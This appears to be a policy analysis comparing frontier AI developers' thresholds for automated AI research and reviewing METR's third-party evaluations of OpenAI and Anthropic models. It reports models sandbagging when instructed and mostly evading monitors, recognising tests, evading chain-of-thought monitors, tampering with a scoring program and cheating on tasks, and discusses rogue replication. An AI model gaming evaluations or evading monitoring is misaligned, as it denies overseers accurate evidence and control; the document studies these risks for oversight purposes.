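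A model first reached the Critical level in another category, cybersecurity. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in that category. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new safeguards, which include encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all its tool use and testing its alignment before internal use. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the safeguards until it complied. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

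The rule for a model at the Critical level in self-improvement is almost identical, so a halt under that rule could also be partial and short. Its length depends on how quickly OpenAI can write a standard and decide that it has met that standard.

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in a category if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support this claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the April revision divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model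 above "medium" risk, a level the revision abolished.

This clause makes most sense for misuse. If people can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, another such model may add little danger. The clause makes less sense for self-improvement, because a second company with automated research adds a second place where people could lose control of AI. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to honestly meet the condition on overall risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has.

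### Who decides

The framework covers all frontier models meant for release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best tools available, but treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

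The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts or outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence, so a score above or below an indicative threshold doesn't determine its decision. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also assesses a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy.

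The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The only check above the leadership is the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

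OpenAI commits to working with third parties on capability tests only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It may leave out or summarise information when it publishes the results, to protect intellectual property or safety.

The May 2026 post calls this self-certification and notes that the GPT-5.5 system card listed an outside evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement. METR tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, soon afterwards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported capability tests by the nonprofit SecureBio in biology and by the security company Irregular in cybersecurity, but only its own tests for self-improvement.

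### The five internal tests

OpenAI introduced its current tests of AI research capability with GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 and used them again for GPT-6 Astra. Models were close to saturating one of the older tests, a software engineering benchmark called Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, turned out to contain problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
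|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct low-level programs (kernels) for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a starting version |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one H100, a powerful AI chip | Share of the original training time saved |
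| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing small model in five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap closed between that model and a reference version trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems, mostly from public competitions | Percentile rank among strong solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to researchers' daily work. OpenAI expects debugging to give an early sign of research ability, because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new. Bugs also waste compute, so fixing them faster would directly help research. The test includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without being told what to look for.

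GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. In discussing the result, OpenAI doesn't state the threshold. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI states the threshold and explains how it was chosen, for instance as the score that the top fifth of human experts reached.

On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model in about 28% of the original time. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and performed strongly on kernels. OpenAI cautioned that tuning a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate one at the frontier.

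In the post-training test, a second model checks each attempt for cheating, such as training on the questions later used for scoring, and any attempt it flags gets zero. All five tests have a clear goal set by someone else, so they are weak measures of research taste.

A low score is also reassuring only if the model tried to do well. OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by instructing Astra to do badly on 50 tasks from Monorepo-Bench and to hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught none of the cases. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also had access to Astra's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the self-improvement tests.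 But the framework calls for OpenAI to overcome sandbagging or assume a higher score, and OpenAI can do neither with confidence if it cannot tell when a model is sandbagging.

### From below High to High

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement on 3 September 2026. Within a week, it announced that it had reached a milestone in automating its research (Pogorelec, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Its agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

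These statements are hard to reconcile with the rating. An assistant who works the same hours as the researcher adds one day's work per day, so three days seems like more than High requires. However, the figure measures the quantity of work, while High requires the equivalent of a very good engineer, and agents can do a lot of work that no one would have paid an engineer to do. Even so, the threshold concerns AI's effect on OpenAI's researchers, so a figure for their actual work is more direct evidence than a score on 41 bugs.

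On 17 November, OpenAI launched its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated Astra High and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at that level, so GPT-5.6 had also been below it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess whether a model reaches High from further assessments included for information.

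The new rating added little to what OpenAI already had to do, because both GPT-6.2 models were rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and the High security controls already applied to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with acknowledging the level, increasing monitoring and checking the model's alignment, but did not expect these steps to be enough "if it mattered most". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought.

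A day after the launch, OpenAI published a broader set of measures in *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover how much its staff use agents and what this costs compared with human labour, where researchers spend their time, and what they think of working with AI. OpenAI also counts the experiments its researchers run and the lines of code they change, and keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These measures come closer to the definition of High than the task suite does, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress because agents can produce them easily.

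OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay with a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. Kahn reported that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown, but the framework does not require one between its High and Critical levels. A model rated High could double, triple or quadruple the pace of research, and OpenAI would have to halt only if it decided the model was a superhuman research scientist.

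## Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026. Google identifies ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

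Two of these levels concern machine learning research and development, Google's term for AI research. Google treats this ability as making other dangers worse, because a model that speeds up AI research could leave society less able to deal with misuse, models that pursue the wrong goals, and wider disruption.

### The acceleration and automation levels

A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google gives no figure for "substantially", whereas Anthropic requires a doubling and OpenAI mentions a fivefold pace in its Critical level. Google also doesn't specify whether it means its own progress or the whole field's. Because the level describes something that has already happened, Google cannot confirm that a new model has reached it by testing the model before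 anyone has used it for research.

A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one of them. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace all its research staff, except that Anthropic allows the model to cost up to five times as much as the people. A model that could do all the work at three times the cost would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. If it means just one team, Google's level could be much easier to reach, since a single team might do unusually routine work.

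Google recommends a security level for acceleration and another for automation, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For acceleration it recommends level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own. Google expects the speedup to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who had only the weights would gain less. For automation it recommends level 4, which may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more capable ones in a short time.

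These are recommendations for the whole field, and Google may apply less security than recommended. It can judge its existing security adequate if, for example, that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

### Alert thresholds

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, meant to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on test results, expert opinion and other information. The framework does not specify alert scores for the two research levels.

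When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with help from outside experts "as needed", and then writes a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards, but if Google considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. This is sensible when a benchmark has turned out to be too easy, but it also means that an alert doesn't commit Google to any particular safeguard.

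For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore assess the research levels using both tests of the model and information about how much AI is speeding up its own work. For the acceleration level, that information is probably better evidence than the tests, but outsiders can check it only if Google shows them internal records.

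Version 3.1 also introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but less than severe harm. The one in this area concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". A model could reach this level without being much use as a researcher. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the risk, including from internal use, and add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought if it finds that risk unacceptable.

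### Safeguards for internal use

If a model reaches either research level, Google must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. Version 3.0 of the framework had already extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments (Google DeepMind, 2025).

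This addresses the risk that a model will do its most consequential work before the public sees it. However, Google commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment but sets no equivalent deadline for its first internal use. For example, Google's researchers could use a model for six months before launch. The internal safeguards would apply if the model had reached a research level, but the assessment that would establish this would not be due until launch. Google says it runs its risk process throughout development "as appropriate", and its own productivity data might show sooner that a model had reached that level.

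Later versions of a model need a new full assessment only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier argument about risk. Google counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. After further training, it runs lighter checks to decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

Google requires the safety case only for deployment and can continue developing the model without one as long as it considers security adequate. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper because its Critical level can also halt development. Google's rule is stricter about when competitors' weak safeguards can count. When Google assesses misuse, it may consider that other companies already offer similar models with weak safeguards. It does not list this factor for AI research safeguards, although it may still compare its security with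 that of other companies. OpenAI allows itself, under certain conditions, to relax its self-improvement safeguards when a competitor lacks them.

Google does not commit to outside testing, but says it "may engage relevant external actors" where appropriate. It also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the new tracked levels and tighter security but called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, since Google describes its governance in one short paragraph and doesn't name the body that accepts safety cases.

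### What Google found for Gemini 4

In 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any area, including AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

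The first finding shows whether the model has reached the acceleration level, which requires progress to have sped up already. The second is less conclusive about the automation level. Humans may stay involved because the model cannot do their part or because the company prefers to keep them involved, and only the first reason shows that the model lacks the ability.

Both findings concern the research process as a whole, so they address the danger more directly than a benchmark score would, but they also depend more on information that only Google has. The Argon report has subsections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, but none for AI research risks.

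Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it Google's strongest and highlights its "long horizon capabilities", which matter for research because experiments can take days. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November, has a card for Argon but no separate card for Carbon. If the two models share an original training run, the framework would treat them as one, and Google would have to do a second full assessment only if it judged that the increase in capability was material.

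### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's February 2025 framework has a single threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that would pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above the threshold without appropriate safeguards.

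This threshold is high, and Amazon has no lower level for models that speed up research. A model that tripled the pace of Amazon's research while people still chose the experiments would not reach the threshold. Google's acceleration level would probably cover such a model, and Anthropic's threshold might too.

Amazon assessed its Nova Premier model under the framework in 2025 and concluded that it was safe to release. METR evaluated the model's AI research capability for Amazon. METR's list of model evaluations includes no report on an Amazon model, so readers have to rely on Amazon's account of the work. The evaluation also gives little reassurance about Nova Premier's successors, because models have improved quickly at research tasks.

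Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, covers AI research under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help. This resembles OpenAI's original category of model autonomy. Tests for such a broad category can identify a model that is generally good at long tasks, but they are not designed to measure whether AI research is speeding up. Microsoft says it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

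### Developers without a threshold

Meta's 2025 framework has no threshold for AI research capability. Meta built it around catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable them, so AI research matters only if it helps bring about one of those outcomes. This is a weakness because a research process that escaped human oversight would be dangerous even if nobody intended to build a weapon with it.

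xAI also set no threshold for AI research in its 2025 framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the company's two main categories of risk as malicious use and loss of control. Automated research could fall under loss of control, but xAI's numerical criterion for that category was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model could pass by being honest and still be able to do most of xAI's research.

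Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none of the twelve frameworks that METR counted in 2025 came from Zhipu or any other Chinese company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, included "uncontrolled AI R&D" in a risk assessment published in July 2025. The laboratory used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, and found that none of the models it tested had reached the yellow line for AI research. The assessment did not require Zhipu or other companies to act on the risk.

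### The frameworks compared

In the table, "outside testing" means that a company's framework promises outside testing. A company can invite testers without having promised to, as Google and Meta did when they took part in METR's 2026 pilot.

| Developer and framework | Threshold for AI research | When testing is due | Outside testing promised? | Internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
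| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Risk Report every three to six months; separate analysis for a significantly more capable release | No; outside review of the report is compulsory only in some cases | Yes, if risks significantly exceed those already reported |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research | Before deployment | Only if OpenAI wants deeper testing and it is "available and feasible" | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier |
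| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Progress substantially faster than before, or a research team fully automated | Before a new model's first external deployment, with limited exceptions | No; Google "may" involve outsiders | Yes, for high-risk uses, but with no fixed date for testing |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Full automation of frontier model development | Before deployment | No general promise; METR evaluated Nova Premier | The main promise concerns deployment |
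| Microsoft (February 2025) | Part of "advanced autonomy" | Before deployment | No firm promise | In part; a risk it cannot reduce would also pause development |
| Meta (2025) | None | No test due for this ability | No | Not for this ability |
| xAI (August 2025) | None | No test due for this ability | No | Not for this ability |
| Zhipu (no framework in METR's 2025 count) | None published | None published | None published | None published |

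## METR's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025

None of the frameworks obliges a company to let METR test a model before release, but OpenAI let METR test two in the second half of 2025. These were GPT-5, released in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November. Both times, METR measured what the model could do, read some of its reasoning, asked OpenAI about matters that testing could not settle, and judged how dangerous the model and its near successors might be. Later models have surpassed both models' scores. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and by March 2026 the longest METR had measured was about twelve hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

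### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method that METR used for both models. The paper's 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour research engineering problems from RE-Bench, METR's test suite for AI research.

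METR first times skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, as they do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. The model then attempts each task about eight times through a scaffold, which is a program that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

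Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success P falls with the logarithm of the human time t:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log2 t − log2 h)))

When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b measures how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. To get a range of uncertainty, METR repeats the fit thousands of times on random resamplings of the tasks and attempts.

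A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the task, so two hours of their work is not equivalent to two hours of an expert insider's. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of an insider's time. This matters for AI research, where a model would be helping people who know their code well.

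### A worked example

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which together determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

For P to be 0.8 at 27 minutes, the exponential term has to equal ¼, so b × log2(289 ÷ 27) = ln 4. The two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart, which gives b = 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(0.41), or about 1.5. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the odds of failure are about two to one and the model should succeed about 33% of the time.

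The same calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes, gives a steeper slope of 0.57.

| Length of task for a person | Claude Opus 4.5, predicted success | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 29% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 19% |

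Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon nearly twice as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but the two models are almost equally reliable on half-hour tasks. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and Opus 4.5 did not improve on that measure.

The figures for long tasks are rough. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, and people had timed six of them. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's fitted curve assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, but one reader of the announcement pointed out that Opus 4.5 had succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. The shorter tasks were mostly about cybersecurity, so the subject of a task can matter as much as its length. In 2026, METR found an error in its fitting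 that had made every curve slightly too flat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that a different statistical model predicted success better than the baseline logistic one.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They trusted this trend more than any single score, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's score in the same direction. METR relied on the trend to reach its verdicts on both OpenAI models.

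### Access before GPT-5

METR's earlier tests of OpenAI's models were more restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o failed all ten trials on machine learning tasks from METR. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and testing ended on 9 September. After six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities, because small changes to the scaffold had substantially improved its results and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. METR had 15 days with earlier versions of o3, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal test results, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at one RE-Bench task, but it apparently saw o3's outputs and not its raw reasoning, so it might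 have missed deliberate underperformance.

### GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. OpenAI says in the model's system card that it shared all the key background information METR asked for, and that METR could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests.

METR considered three ways in which GPT-5 could lead to catastrophe. It might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It might mislead researchers about its own abilities or sabotage AI development. Or it might be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring the resources it needs to run independently of people and keeping them when people try to shut it down. METR tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely, and would probably remain so after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

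The tenfold figure refers to how fast researchers work compared with having no AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds for the pace of AI progress. It is also high enough that a model could have tripled researchers' output without reaching it. METR's conclusion therefore gives little evidence about whether GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's much lower High threshold.

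METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI's system card rounds this to 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% range from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, and lists o3's horizon as 1 hour 30 minutes. GPT-5 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure, but METR identified at least seven tasks that the model never solved because of real limits on its ability.

The horizon that would have worried METR was much longer than GPT-5's. In its November report, METR described a horizon just under 20 hours as "still below what we consider necessary" for catastrophe through automated research or rogue replication. To reach 20 hours, GPT-5's horizon would have had to grow almost ninefold, or a little over three doublings. That would take about 22 months at the long-run pace, or about a year at the faster pace of one doubling every four months.

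METR could look for sandbagging directly because it had access to GPT-5's raw chain of thought. A monitor based on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. People who read the reasoning noticed that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. In one run, it correctly identified METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, in which it had to repair a small language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words) had been shuffled. METR publishes that task, so GPT-5 may have encountered it in training. In other runs, it guessed the test or the tester wrongly.

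A model that recognises a test could deliberately lower its score. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have done this, because METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures, but it thought that faking the results consistently without leaving traces was well beyond current models. The automated review of the reasoning also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

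METR also noted that if it had found a serious risk from internal use or theft, the best time to act would already have passed. Its conclusions therefore covered both GPT-5 and a further step of development.

### What OpenAI had to vouch for

METR asked OpenAI to complete a written checklist about how OpenAI had trained the model and what else the company knew. The first three assumptions in the table come from both evaluations, and METR added the last two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

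| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR, in summary | If the answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide things | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and its reasoning should be as easy to monitor as METR assumed | The model might have fooled METR's checks |
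| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted them. In August, it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance; in November, it had shared any that it knew of | The measured horizon could be far too short |
| The model had no easy chance to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical use | The model could interfere with the evidence |
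| A 20-hour upper limit on the horizon was reasonable | Confidential information | The forecast could be too low |

The checklist gives testers information that black-box testing can miss. A tester can run a model thousands of times without learning whether the company trained it to keep its reasoning tidy, but the company's researchers know. Written answers also make it harder for a company to mislead a tester by omission. METR said the background information on GPT-5 made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations.

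However, METR did not verify any of OpenAI's answers to its November checklist and said it was assuming they were true. OpenAI ruled out only "direct" training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, but a model might also learn to leave things out of its reasoning from training that rewards only its final answers. Even honest answers would not reveal problems that OpenAI had not noticed.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

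METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. The next day, it got access to the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist. A second version arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the second version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so rerunning tests after a late correction can use up much of the time available.

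GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. METR called this an improvement in line with the trend, then checked whether its estimate could be far too low.

METR's treatment of cheating had some effect on the estimated horizon. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating, which METR scored as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also excluding seven tasks that METR identified as broken or ambiguous gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range up to 17.4 hours, still below 20 hours. In METR's 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

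METR also set two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it made five attempts in total at each project. All of them failed, although one attempt at the stargazing program got further than GPT-5 had.

METR had less evidence on sandbagging. It found no sign of it in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, but some of these came from the early version of the model, and they didn't cover most of the tasks used to calculate the score. The monitor it used had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. The reasoning also contained odd phrases such as "code illusions", which apparently meant solutions that might not work. Such phrases make reasoning harder to check, though METR saw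 no attempt to conceal anything.

### The argument from the trend

METR's case that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max added little risk was mainly a forecast. METR found that the model fitted the existing trend, then estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's past models and projected them six months ahead. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had an equally capable model 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other ways of doing the calculation gave results below 20 hours.

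Finally, METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon could not speed up researchers tenfold as long as people had to check its code. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. METR also expected models to do worse in real work than on its tasks. In its trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster.

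This reasoning depends on people still checking the code. If a company stopped reviewing most of what its agents wrote, the limit would disappear. METR would reply that agents that fail a fifth of day-long tasks are too unreliable to work with so little review. That is plausible for 2025, but automated tests catch many failures, and a company racing its competitors might accept the ones they miss.

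The trend was also less certain than the forecast assumed. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, up 55% from 138, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR changed the tasks. *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about eight and a half hours in six months, or about 12 hours with the extra 60 days. METR's worst case was therefore close to what the faster trend would normally produce.

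The OpenAI models METR had tested by 20 March 2026 appear to have stayed below the upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. The longest horizon METR had measured for any company's model by then was just under 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast covered only OpenAI, but this competitor's model came within an hour and a half of the limit before the six months were over.

METR could not have measured a 20-hour horizon with the tasks it had. In November, it calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the broken tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tests could show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well short of the danger level, but not when a later model reached it.

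METR also said it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. A company would usually know about such a change before an outsider did. If OpenAI had changed its training in a way that made the next model much more capable, METR's test of the current model would not have revealed it. A later test would, but perhaps only after months of internal use. A change that taught the model to hide its reasoning could go unnoticed for longer, because it might not affect the score. METR relied on the checklist to guard against both kinds of change, but readers could not assess the information behind the 20-hour limit because it was confidential.

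In August, METR had defined an incremental improvement as one no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. A developer can't tell whether its next model meets that definition until it has built and measured the model. METR admitted that the definition was circular and switched to a fixed period of six months. Small improvements can also add up to a large one, even if each model seems harmless compared with the last. The 20-hour limit addresses this because it stays the same as models improve.

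The November evaluation did not cover general sabotage of the developer's work, a danger METR had considered in August. METR had found it harder to decide what an assessment of sabotage should cover, and thought a convincing one might need much closer collaboration with the company. A low time horizon is less reassuring about sabotage, because a model can sabotage work without speeding up research.

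### OpenAI's power over the report

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Both sides understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish any work that relied only on access the public now had. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, including everything METR inferred from the checklist. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

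## METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026

In June 2026, METR reported on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon, the measure its 2025 reports had relied on. In September, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and in November it published results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks.

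### What OpenAI provided

METR had API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI provided a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, its coding tool. It also updated its answers to the main claims in a questionnaire from METR's pilot risk assessment earlier that year.

The version without safeguards is less likely to refuse a task, and the setup guide helps testers use software that suits the model, so they are less likely to underestimate what it can do.

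### Three answers from one set of runs

METR ran the model on the suite of software tasks it had introduced in January. A model attempts each task in the suite six times, and METR then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in the results. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

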